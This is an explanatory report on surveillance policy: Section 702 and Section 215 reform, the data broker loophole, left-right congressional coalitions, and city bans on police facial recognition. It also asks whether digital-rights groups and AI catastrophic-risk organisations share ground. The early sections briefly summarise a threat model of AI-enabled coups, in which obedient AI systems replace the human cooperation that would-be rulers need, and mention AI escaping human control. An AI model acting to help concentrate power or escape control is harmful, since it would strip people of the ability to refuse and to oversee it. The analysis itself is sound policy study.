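# Opposition to AI-enabled surveillance and power concentration as common ground between digital-rights groups and AI catastrophic-risk organisations

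## The two movements and what an alliance between them would require

On 19 March 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Encode AI, known for warning about the dangers of very advanced AI, signed a letter to Congress about surveillance law. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which have opposed government surveillance for decades, signed it too. *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (Demand Progress, 2026) urged congressional leaders not to renew a foreign-intelligence power unless agencies had to get a court order before buying Americans' personal data.

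The signers came from two movements. Digital-rights groups defend privacy, free expression and due process against digital surveillance. Catastrophic-risk organisations work mainly on very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI, and most of them did little work on surveillance at first. Some have moved closer to the digital-rights groups because they fear that a small group could use AI to take power and keep it, and such a group would want to watch everyone else. It is less clear whether this makes the two movements allies, since they differ in their methods, their funders and, above all, what they want from the state.

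### Digital-rights groups

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), founded in 1990, is a fair example of the digital-rights side. Its staff litigate, analyse policy, organise activists and write privacy software. EFF's *2025 Annual Report* reports 46 amicus briefs that year (arguments to a court from someone who is not a party to the case). EFF also sued the federal personnel office, the Department of Government Efficiency and Elon Musk over the privacy of millions of people, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction in June 2025. Another suit challenged San Jose's warrantless use of automatic licence-plate readers.

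Much of the work is local, because cities buy a good deal of the equipment that police use. Activists lobby councils over purchases and ordinances, and EFF keeps a public database of police surveillance technology with more than 15,000 entries. Other groups specialise in different work. Access Now, for instance, runs a helpline for people whose devices or accounts are at risk.

Digital-rights groups fear a government that can follow anyone, learn whom they meet and what they believe, and punish dissent. They also fear the companies that collect the data. They treat AI as one more tool that these governments and companies can use. EFF argues that regulators should look at who uses AI, which products they use and how. For privacy harms, it recommends a comprehensive privacy law over special rules for AI. It also wants new firms to be able to compete with today's largest ones.

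Digital-rights groups differ in how they are funded. EFF's *Annual Report 2024* lists income of $33.2 million for the financial year 2023–24. Individuals gave $19.2 million of that, including $11.7 million in legacies, which can vary a lot from year to year. Another $6.1 million came from class-action settlements, where courts sometimes direct money to a charity, and less than $0.8 million came from foundation grants. Access Now's *Funding* page lists foundations and development agencies as its main supporters, among them Sweden's aid agency ($2.7 million in a single grant of February 2025) and the Danish foreign ministry, with smaller sums from Meta, Apple and Microsoft. European governments therefore help fund a movement that spends much of its time opposing governments. Access Now says it refuses money that might influence its positions.

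### Catastrophic-risk organisations

A catastrophic risk here means a chance of harm so large or lasting that society could not simply recover and correct the mistake. Examples include an engineered pandemic, an AI system that escapes human control, and a dictatorship that nobody can remove. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes the institute's mission as steering powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from "extreme large-scale risks". Encode, a small advocacy team, names bioweapons, harm to children, the erosion of individual liberty and loss of human control as risks.

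Encode works mostly through legislation on frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. It sponsored California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to be open about their safety measures and protects employees who report dangers. It also says it contributed to New York's RAISE Act, which requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and to Illinois's SB 315, which adds third-party audits. Encode has built an unusual coalition to get such laws passed. Introducing an interview with Encode's founder, Zershaaneh Qureshi lists family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers among its members.

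Forethought describes itself in *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* as a small research nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. It says it also advises staff at frontier AI companies on the risks it has identified. This advice is lab policy work, which means trying to change the rules that a developer sets for its own models and employees without waiting for a law.

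The two categories overlap. Encode began in 2020 as Encode Justice. According to InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a hostile profile by a conservative watchdog, it first worked on AI in criminal justice and surveillance. Its Georgia chapter joined EFF's network of local groups in 2024. Encode has roots in both movements, so its signature on a surveillance letter is weaker evidence of a new alliance than FLI's.

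Catastrophic-risk organisations get their money from far fewer people. On its *Finances* page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) attributes its long-term stability to a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. FLI takes no money from governments, large technology companies or AI developers. Musk, whom EFF sued in 2025, funded FLI's first research grants a decade earlier, but FLI now refuses money from his AI company. According to FLI's *Financial Statements*, one donor supplied 99% of its revenue in 2025, and $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit with FLI's executive director on its board. FLI spent $46.2 million that year, of which $26.7 million went to other charities. Encode is one of the groups it supports. The remaining $19.5 million is close to EFF's yearly budget of about $22 million.

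Larger funders back these organisations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has endorsed Forethought and recommends it to donors, according to the appeal *Forethought has room for more funding*. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than ten times EFF's income for 2023–24. Judging by the stated purposes, little of this money is for fighting surveillance. Still, if the two movements ever pooled their resources, the catastrophic-risk organisations would have access to much more money than the digital-rights groups.

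### Targeted and mass surveillance

Digital-rights groups do not object to every wiretap, because they distinguish between targeted and mass surveillance. In targeted surveillance, investigators start with a person they have some reason to suspect, and they normally put that reason to a judge before they listen to calls or open messages. In mass surveillance, an agency first gathers records about whole populations without suspecting anyone in particular (bulk collection), then looks for people of interest.

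Some programmes are hard to classify as either targeted or mass surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the power at issue in the March letter, lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners overseas without individual warrants. Its defenders call it targeted because every target is a foreigner overseas. But the agencies also keep those foreigners' conversations with Americans, and can search them for a particular American's messages without a warrant, a practice that EPIC (2026) and its partners call the backdoor search loophole. *Letter of Support*, from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that has little in common with the ACLU on economic policy, describes the result as "a mass domestic surveillance program".

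Supporters of Section 702 see it as a foreign-intelligence tool that works under supervision. About forty former senior officials, including John Brennan of the CIA and Chris Wray of the FBI, urged Congress to renew it in April 2026, according to the news digest *IC Oversight & Authorities* (2026). The digest also cites a report by staff of the federal privacy oversight board that put the FBI's compliance with the search rules at 98.5% and recorded a fall in searches about Americans from 57,000 to 7,400. These figures are second-hand, and a senator quoted in the Congressional Record's *Volume 172, Number 67* (2026) said that the surveillance court had found major compliance problems in March. The main objection would remain even with perfect compliance, because the FBI can follow all the current rules without asking a judge for a warrant.

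The data broker loophole raises the same issue more starkly. Data brokers are companies that gather and sell personal information, much of it from phones. An agency needs a court order to compel a company to hand over records of someone's movements, but it can buy them without one. The senator named the FBI, the immigration and border agencies and the Pentagon as buyers. Advertisers can buy the same records, but they cannot arrest anyone, so their access is a weak defence of the government's. The forty former officials argued more narrowly that rules on data brokers are "fundamentally distinct from FISA" and do not belong in a bill to renew Section 702.

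### What AI replaces

For most of history, surveillance required people to listen to tapped lines and read intercepted letters. Agencies could collect far more than their staff could review, and this backlog unintentionally protected some privacy. AI can sort recordings, match faces and combine purchased records for an entire population, so the number of analysts no longer limits how much agencies can review. This is why the March letter's signers wanted a court order to be required before the data reached an AI system.

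AI catastrophic-risk organisations start from a similar observation about power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse. If AI systems could do the work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need their cooperation, and refusal would lose most of its force.

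Power concentration means that control over political, military or economic decisions passes to a very small group. One route to it is an AI-enabled coup, in which such a group seizes a state using AI systems in place of the human supporters that a coup normally needs. This may lead to entrenchment, where those in power become so secure that elections, courts, rivals or revolt can no longer remove them.

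Both movements worry about surveillance. Digital-rights groups see it as a present harm to the person watched. Forethought also sees it as a way to find and target political opponents, which loyal AI in government offices would make easier even without robot soldiers. Location data is already on sale, whereas Forethought wrote in April 2025 that its coup scenarios depended on AI far more advanced than anything then available. A reader who thinks such AI is decades away can still worry about the sale of location data.

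### Four degrees of cooperation

"Alliance" can mean almost anything from a shared opinion to a merger, so it helps to separate four degrees of cooperation.

The weakest form of alliance is the parallel statement, in which two organisations independently object to the same thing. For example, EFF wants the data broker loophole closed, and Encode warns on its home page that AI can erode individual liberty. Neither had to consult the other, and either could drop the subject without breaking a promise.

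Signing a joint text requires a little more, because both sides accept a common demand and so take a joint position. The March letter qualifies. But signing takes little commitment, and Demand Progress' *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress to Oppose* (2026) lists 133 signatories, including a teachers' union and several anti-nuclear groups. A missing signature is also hard to interpret. EFF did not sign the March letter, yet it had signed a letter on reforming Section 702 that the Brennan Center (2025) published three months earlier.

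Shared campaign work takes staff time and money, because partners have to plan together, divide the tasks and keep working after the launch announcement. Solidarity Over Surveillance, a coalition that began in May 2026, is an example from the digital-rights side. Its members promise trainings, public-records requests and pressure on data brokers. Free Press' *Dozens of Civil-Rights and Civil-Liberties Groups Launch 'Solidarity Over Surveillance'* (2026) lists Fight for the Future and the NAACP among the founding members, but no catastrophic-risk organisation.

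The most demanding degree of alliance is giving up a policy that the partner opposes. If a safety group wanted a federal register of everyone who rents large amounts of computing power, but withdrew the idea because its privacy partners objected, that would show that it valued the alliance more than the policy. The same would be true of a digital-rights group that stopped opposing such a register for its partners' sake. Evidence of such concessions is scarce because organisations often drop proposals without announcing it. Conceding would also be different for the two sides, since EFF would have to justify it to more than 30,000 members and FLI to a board of five.

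### Limiting the state and using it

The central difficulty is that digital-rights groups mainly want to limit the state, while catastrophic-risk organisations often ask the state to control AI. Encode's laws cause little conflict because they give officials and auditors more information about a few large companies but not about ordinary citizens. The conflict is sharper over centralising proposals, meaning safety measures that give one state, agency, company or international body more control over AI or more ability to monitor the people who use it. An agency strong enough to stop a dangerous AI project anywhere in the country would need to know who is running one, and a later government could use that knowledge for other purposes. Some people on the safety side share this worry. According to the cryptocurrency news site 36crypto, Buterin, FLI's largest donor, has criticised the organisation's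 turn towards political campaigning and warned that centralised strategies can become fragile or too restrictive. Forethought also advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless centralisation is necessary to reduce other risks. People who rate the danger of runaway AI highest will find that exception easiest to invoke, and civil-liberties lawyers have heard similar arguments about terrorism for years.

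## The left-right coalition against bulk surveillance, 2013 to 2024

In the summer of 2013, the argument that surveillance was needed to prevent terrorism met unusual resistance in Congress. On 5 June the press published a secret court order for Americans' telephone records, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor. Other documents he leaked described how the agency collected foreigners' messages under Section 702. Liberal Democrats and libertarian Republicans, who disagreed about most other things, spent the next eleven years trying to limit both programmes.

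### Phone records under Section 215

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the main surveillance law Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, let the FBI request business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The requests went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. According to a Justice Department letter printed in the Congressional Record (2013), the court ordered phone companies to produce the numbers dialled and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA stored these records, and about every 90 days a judge decided whether to renew the programme. Analysts could search the records for a number only if specific facts gave reasonable suspicion that it belonged to a terrorist group on a list approved by the court. The same letter reports that they searched for fewer than 300 numbers or other identifiers in 2012.

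The dispute was over the meaning of "relevant". The department argued that the whole collection was relevant because nobody could know in advance which records would matter, and investigators needed all of them to find the few that did. It also relied on a 1979 Supreme Court ruling that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, since the phone company already has them. Jim Sensenbrenner, the Republican who was the PATRIOT Act's principal author, replied that this went far beyond relevance in any ordinary subpoena. He had a point, because it is hard to think of a large set of records that would not be relevant on the department's reading. There were real limits on searching the records, but they applied only after the government had collected everyone's.

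Congress had supervised the programme, though not very closely. The department said it had briefed the intelligence and judiciary committees many times. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, replied that the latest annual report her committee had received on Section 215 was eight sentences long. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had warned the public about a secret interpretation of the law two years before the leak, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*, but the public did not learn what the interpretation was until Snowden revealed it.

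### A narrow defeat and a law

Seven weeks after the first leak, Michigan representatives Justin Amash, a Republican, and John Conyers, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to the defence spending bill. It would have limited collection under Section 215 to records about a person under investigation. This was less strict than requiring a warrant, for which the government must show a judge probable cause. Even so, *Vote Note on AMASH AMENDMENT TO HR 2397* (2013), from the office of California Republican Rep. McClintock, defended the proposal by citing the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. McClintock conceded that terrorists would be easier to catch without such limits, and easier still with a soldier stationed in every home.

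Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, told members that "this and the other program" had stopped 54 terrorist attacks in the United States and Europe. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who had led a platoon in Iraq, said that anyone looking for a needle in a haystack needs the haystack. He added that soldiers who capture one terrorist may have only hours to stop the next, and that phone companies would not keep the records long enough.

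The White House lobbied hard against the amendment, according to The Hill's *House rejects effort to curb NSA surveillance powers, 205-217*. Roll Call's *Amash NSA Push Falls Just Short After Spirited Debate* (2013) lists the leaders of both parties among those who voted against it. The amendment failed by twelve votes. The ACLU (2013) was encouraged by the close vote and called the status quo "untenable".

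Rogers's claim about 54 attacks had counted two programmes together. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that weighs counter-terrorism measures against privacy, examined the phone records separately in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* (2014) quotes the board as saying that it had not found a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. The board recommended ending the programme, although two of its five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented, as Free Government Information notes. After years of collection, the government had little evidence that the records helped, and the claim about 54 attacks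 was no longer a strong argument for keeping them, though a defender could still say that they might help with some future plot.

The USA Freedom Act took two more years to pass. Republican senators filibustered one version in 2014. The sponsors then proposed a compromise that, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*, satisfied many civil-liberties groups, the intelligence agencies and the Obama administration. A federal appeals court helped by ruling in May 2015 that the bulk collection was illegal. The House passed the bill a week later, and the Senate followed on 2 June by 67 votes to 32. MPR News' *Senate approves USA Freedom Act, Obama signs it, after amendments fail* (2015) describes how Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, spent that day working to defeat amendments. Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, complained that the bill made America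 less able to protect itself.

The act went further than the Amash amendment. It prohibited bulk collection under Section 215 and under two other powers that agencies might have used instead, according to a House Judiciary Committee summary, *USA Freedom Act*. It also banned requests for all the records of a state, city or postal code. It left Section 702 largely unchanged.

### How Section 702 works

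Congress created Section 702 in 2008, partly to give a secret Bush administration programme a legal basis. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send certifications to the surveillance court that describe the categories of foreign intelligence agencies want and the rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching messages. The judges review the categories and rules but do not approve each target.

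NSA analysts then choose foreigners overseas and list their email addresses, phone numbers or similar identifiers. The government sends directives to communications companies, which must hand over the matching messages and are paid for doing so. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the number of targets at 246,073 and the number of communications in the hundreds of millions. Officials call the capture of Americans' messages to these people "incidental collection", and it happens often because there are so many targets.

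The backdoor search comes later, when an FBI agent enters an American's name, phone number or email address into the Section 702 database. The agent must think the search is reasonably likely to return useful information. But the agent generally does not have to suspect the American of anything or ask anyone outside the agency for permission, according to a 2023 oversight board report quoted by Fortune (2023).

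Defenders of these searches say that the government already holds the messages lawfully, so reformers are asking for a second warrant. A member who supported the warrant rule complained about the phrase "second warrant" in the April 2024 debate, according to the Congressional Record. The phrase is odd because no judge issued a first warrant. The defenders' better argument is that collecting the messages did not require one, because the Fourth Amendment does not protect foreigners abroad. That explains why the NSA may collect the conversation, but it does not settle whether the FBI may later search for the American's half of it.

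### Documented abuses and the case for the programme

The FBI broke its own search rules on a large scale. *HOUSE DIVIDED*, from the conservative news site The Daily Signal, reports more than 278,000 improper uses of the database. This figure counts searches, and one person can account for several. The FBI could also run many names at once under a single justification, which it called a batch job. According to Lawfare, the surveillance court found in 2022 that the FBI's heavy use of batch jobs had not followed the proper procedures. The FBI therefore probably made far fewer than 278,000 separate bad decisions, but each could expose many people.

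EPIC's *45-day Extension of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), a coalition letter, lists improper searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, members of Congress and their staff, journalists, political commentators, and protesters on the left and the right. These cases helped the coalition more than the large totals could, because politicians in either party could imagine their own donors being searched for.

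The FBI then tightened its procedures. Its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 (The Record, *FBI searched Section 702 database half as much in 2023*) and to 5,518 in 2024 (Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). The size of the fall suggests that internal rules can greatly reduce such searches. However, EPIC and its partners say that after Congress added new rules in 2024, the FBI ran some searches through an "advanced filter function" and wrongly treated them as exempt. If so, the latest totals may be too low.

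The evidence that Section 702 is useful is much better than the evidence for the phone records programme. The Washington Times (2023) reported that all five members of the oversight board agreed the programme was valuable and had uncovered serious terrorist threats. They disagreed about Americans' data. The board recommended that agencies show a court probable cause before searching for an American, and two members refused to sign the report. The board also noted, in passages collected by the Brennan Center, that the government could not name one criminal prosecution that had come from close to five million searches about Americans.

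A 2026 report by the board's staff was more favourable to the searches. According to the Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, it found that searches about Americans had helped to stop several threats to life and infrastructure. Almost two-thirds of the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, contained Section 702 information. By then the board had only one member, because President Trump had fired its three Democrats, which makes its independence easier to question. The examples may still be sound. They are a good reason not to ban the searches, but they are evidence against requiring a warrant only in cases where the FBI could neither have persuaded a judge to grant one nor used an emergency exception. The Daily Brief figure covers the whole Section 702 programme, which would continue under a warrant rule for searches about Americans.

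### The data broker loophole

The government can also buy records without using either power. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* traces the practice to a 1986 privacy law, which stops phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to the government. The law does not mention data brokers, which barely existed at the time, so a company can sell the data to a broker, which can then sell it to an agency.

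In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain location records from mobile phones. Government lawyers take the ruling to cover only records that the government compels a company to produce, so on their view an agency can buy the records without a warrant, as any other customer could. In *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compares this to police giving a landlord an envelope of cash instead of getting a warrant.

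In one case, the Defense Department bought detailed location data taken from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users worldwide, some of them American. The purchased file may not have covered all of the app's users. The warrant rule exists to protect information like this, which shows where people go and, because of the app it came from, also indicates their religion.

One security argument for letting the government buy data is that if China can buy Americans' records, a ban would put only the US government at a disadvantage. The Brennan Center replies that the Justice Department now restricts exports of sensitive data to China and several other countries, and that Chinese practice is a poor guide to American rights. *Law Enforcement Statement on House Passage* (2024), from the National Association of Police Organizations (NAPO), warned that a ban would delay help for victims and take away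 lawful tools for solving crimes. The Brennan Center answers that officers needed court orders for the same information until quite recently, and that nobody has shown that this harmed public safety. That reply is fair for records the police could once get only by court order, but weaker for data that did not exist in such quantities until brokers began to assemble it.

### Two votes in April 2024

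Section 702 was close to expiring in April 2024 when nineteen House Republicans joined the Democrats to block the first attempt to renew it. When the bill came back, Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, and Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, were among the sponsors of an amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans. House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series II* (2024) lists the amendment's exceptions for imminent threats to life, searches with the person's consent and known signs of a cyberattack. Communications Daily's *House Approves FISA Extension as Warrant Provision Narrowly Fails* (2024) reported that President Biden opposed the amendment. It failed on 12 April in a tied House vote of 212 to 212.

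The coalition also lost ground that day when the House voted 236 to 186 to widen the definition of the companies that must help with Section 702 surveillance. Supporters wanted to reach one type of company, but its identity was classified, so they wrote the provision broadly enough to hide it. Civil-liberties groups say the wording now covers ordinary businesses whose equipment carries communications. Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to fix it, but Congress still had not done so two years later. The Senate passed the renewal by 60 votes to 34, according to Plural's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024).

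On 17 April, five days after the tie, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The bill, which never became law, would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying several kinds of sensitive data without a court order. EPIC (2024) names eight sponsors, including the conservatives Warren Davidson, Biggs and Thomas Massie and the liberals Jerrold Nadler, Lofgren and Jayapal. Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican who voted no, argued in his office's *Murphy Statement on Fourth Amendment Is Not for Sale Act* (2024) that the bill would destroy credible surveillance and hinder efforts to stop threats in time.

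### What held the coalition together

Members of the coalition had to agree on very little. They usually demanded that officials get a judge's permission before looking at an American's records, which left open how much surveillance the country needed. Conyers stressed in 2013 that the NSA would keep its budget and could continue any surveillance connected to an actual investigation. Members also had different reasons for their support. Ted Poe, a Texas Republican, talked about British general search warrants, while Jared Polis, a Colorado Democrat, worried about trade and American jobs.

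Outside Congress, the coalition worked in much the same way. In *Protect Fourth Amendment Rights in the Next Reauthorization of FISA Section 702* (2026), Americans for Prosperity asks for a warrant rule and an end to the data broker loophole, as the ACLU and Demand Progress do. Both the Libertas Institute, a free-market think tank, and Color Of Change, a racial-justice group, signed EPIC's 2026 letter. An organisation that wanted strict federal control of AI could sign such a letter too, because signing would not commit it to a general view of the state.

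Expiry dates mattered at least as much as the wording. Congress had written sunset clauses into these powers, so leaders who disliked reform could not simply ignore it. In 2015 parts of the PATRIOT Act lapsed on a Sunday because the Senate could not agree, and senators passed the USA Freedom Act that Tuesday (American Booksellers Association, *Senate Passes USA FREEDOM Act by 67–32 Vote*). The purchase of data had no such deadline, which probably helps explain why the Senate could let the 2024 bill die and why reformers have since tried to attach the same measure to the renewal of Section 702. The Section 702 deadline is weaker than it looks, though, because yearly certifications can keep collection going after the law expires.

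The coalition's weakness is that many of its votes depend on who is president. The totals in the table below match official House records. The party splits for 2013 and 2015 come from The Hill and ProPublica's *House Vote 224*. Those for 2024 come from *Friday, April 12th, 2024* (2024) and *Wednesday, April 17th, 2024* (2024) by the House Republican Cloakroom, the party's floor office.

| House vote | Result | Republicans (yes–no) | Democrats (yes–no) |
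|---|---|---|---|
| Amash-Conyers amendment, July 2013 | Failed, 205–217 | 94–134 | 111–83 |
| USA Freedom Act, May 2015 | Passed, 338–88 | 196–47 | 142–41 |
| Warrant amendment, 12 April 2024 | Failed, 212–212 | 128–86 | 84–126 |
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, 17 April 2024 | Passed, 219–199 | 123–90 | 96–109 |

A Democrat was president for all four votes, so the presidency cannot explain every change. In 2013 most Democrats voted against their own president's programme, and most Republicans voted to keep it. By 2024 the majorities had reversed, with about 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats supporting the warrant amendment. The votes concerned different programmes, and many Republicans had by then come to believe that the FBI was biased against them.

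The next change is easier to link to who was president. In 2024 Donald Trump urged Republicans to "KILL" the surveillance law, while most House Democrats voted to renew it. In 2026, when he was back in office and demanded a renewal without amendments, all but four House Democrats opposed it, according to Mother Jones. A Democratic aide told the magazine that the change of president had "totally changed the dynamic". Some of those Democrats may have changed their minds after watching how the new administration treated protesters and political opponents, but reformers will not know how many until a Democratic president asks for the same powers.

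## City and state bans on police facial recognition, 2019 to 2026

Campaigners against surveillance had more success with city governments than with Congress. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, and about twenty other cities and a few states passed bans or strict limits by the end of 2021. Legislators soon repealed some of these laws, and police found ways around others. From 2025, federal immigration agents also used facial recognition in places where local police could not.

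### How a face search works

Facial recognition compares a face in a video or photograph with a database of known people to find a likely match (National League of Cities, 2021). A neural network turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers, often several hundred long. The network is trained on huge collections of photographs so that two pictures of the same person produce similar vectors. The software then scores how similar the new vector is to each one in the database, commonly using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

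Two photographs of the same person rarely produce identical vectors, so someone has to choose a threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more people who are in the database.

Police use facial recognition in two ways. In an investigation, a detective submits a picture from a crime scene and usually gets back a ranked list of similar faces. The list may contain plausible candidates even if the offender is not in the database. In live use, cameras scan everyone who walks past, and officers are alerted when a face resembles one on a watchlist. This is a form of remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database.

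Live facial recognition can produce many false alerts even when the software is rarely wrong about any one person. Suppose 100,000 people walk past the cameras, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the software recognises all ten. If it also wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 of the others to someone on the list, officers would get about 100 false alerts (99,990 ÷ 1,000) and ten correct ones, so about 91% of the alerts would be wrong. The table shows how this percentage changes with the false-match rate.

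| False-match rate per passer-by | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 10 | 91% |

The rate in the table is the chance that a passer-by matches anyone on the watchlist. If 1 in 1,000 were instead the chance of a false match in each comparison, an innocent passer-by checked against a watchlist of 1,000 people would have a 63% chance of setting off an alert (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, treating the comparisons as independent). An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the database.

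The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, runs the best-known accuracy tests. The leading algorithms miss well under 1% of the people they should find when they are given good mugshots and databases of more than a million people. In that test, NIST sets the match threshold so that about 3 in 1,000 searches for people not in the database produce a false match. Pictures from street cameras are usually worse than mugshots. A 2019 NIST study found that many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces in one-to-one comparisons, although the differences were much smaller for the best algorithms.

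With a strict threshold and a short watchlist, police can achieve a false-alert rate far below 1 in 1,000. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, along with 962 arrests. If those figures are right, most of its alerts were correct. The main objection to live scanning must then be that police are checking the identity of millions of people they do not suspect of anything.

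### Wrongful arrests in Detroit

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They had run a facial recognition search on a poor still from the shop's security video, which returned his old driving-licence photo. They then put the photo in a line-up for a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked him. Police held Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft, for about 30 hours.

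The line-up did not independently confirm the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor was comparing him with the same video. A human check does not help much if the human repeats the software's comparison.

In 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone on the basis of a face search alone, or of a line-up that follows directly from one. They also had to review earlier cases in which they had used face searches to get arrest warrants. These rules were not yet in place in 2023, when Detroit officers wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking.

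Known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches police run. But nobody can work out a reliable error rate from them, because police use of the technology is not always easy to track, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021).

### How San Francisco's ban passed

San Francisco's ban was part of a broader law, the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance. City departments had to disclose the surveillance technology they used or planned to use, write policies for it, and get those policies approved by the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, according to WNYC's *San Francisco Approves Ban On Government's Use Of Facial Recognition Technology*. Engadget's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition* (2019) reports that the rules covered licence-plate readers and devices that imitate mobile-phone towers. The city could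 not use facial recognition at all. Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who wrote the ordinance, told colleagues that it was otherwise "not designed to stop the use of any technologies" the city already had, according to Piedmont Exedra's *SF Supes vote to ban facial recognition technology* (2019).

*San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the city's review of its policy to the false arrest of Denise Green. Police had held her at gunpoint after a licence-plate reader misread her plate.

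The ACLU of Northern California named 27 groups in the coalition behind the ordinance. EFF, Fight for the Future and a few others specialised in technology, but most members worked on issues such as racial justice, immigration, homelessness and transgender rights. The coalition was as politically mixed as the one in Congress, and included both the local branch of the Democratic Socialists of America and the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns against federal power.

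Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that facial recognition would help police find suspects and missing people faster and at less cost. He said San Francisco was "more at risk of becoming Cuba than China", according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. Thadani (2019) reported in *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition surveillance technology* that the police expected to need two to four full-time employees to comply with the ordinance.

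The supervisors accepted some amendments the police had suggested and passed the ordinance eight to one. It helped that San Francisco's police were not using facial recognition at the time, according to ABA Journal's *San Francisco supervisors vote to ban facial recognition technology by city agencies*. Castro was therefore defending a possible future benefit, and detectives could not cite a case that the ban would have left unsolved.

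### Other cities, Vermont and Maine

Oakland passed a ban in July 2019, and Boston's council voted unanimously for one in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. That September, Portland, Oregon, banned facial recognition both by the city and by private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. After Floyd's killing in Minneapolis, campaigners there focused on facial recognition, partly because many people feared that police were using it to identify protesters. Vice's *Facial recognition is racist. Why aren't more cities banning it?* describes the months of advocacy that led to the council's unanimous vote for a ban in February 2021.

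In 2020 Vermont barred its police from using facial recognition without the legislature's authorisation, and it later allowed its use in investigations of child sexual exploitation. Maine's 2021 law prohibits most government use, but police investigating a serious crime may ask the FBI or the state's motor-vehicle bureau to run a search if they have probable cause to believe that the person in the picture committed it. They cannot arrest someone on a match alone. Reformers wanted a similar rule for searches of Section 702 data, but with a judge's approval, which Maine does not require.

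Local politics suited the campaigners, partly because city councils are small. In San Francisco, six votes made a majority. Campaigners could also discuss the equipment openly, whereas classified evidence often hampered opponents of Section 702. Success in one city helped campaigns in others, and Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, were already considering bans when San Francisco voted. The protests of 2020 then put pressure on councils to restrain the police. But a later council could repeal a ban as easily as its predecessor had passed it.

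### Repeals and workarounds

By May 2022, rising crime and lobbying by developers had put the bans under pressure, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). Virginia's ban on use by local police lasted a year. Its replacement allowed broad use under what Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* calls "subjective guidelines". The new law also required software with a true-positive rate of at least 98% in NIST's tests. A true-positive rate measures how often the software finds people who are in the database, so this requirement does not limit how often it matches someone who is not in it.

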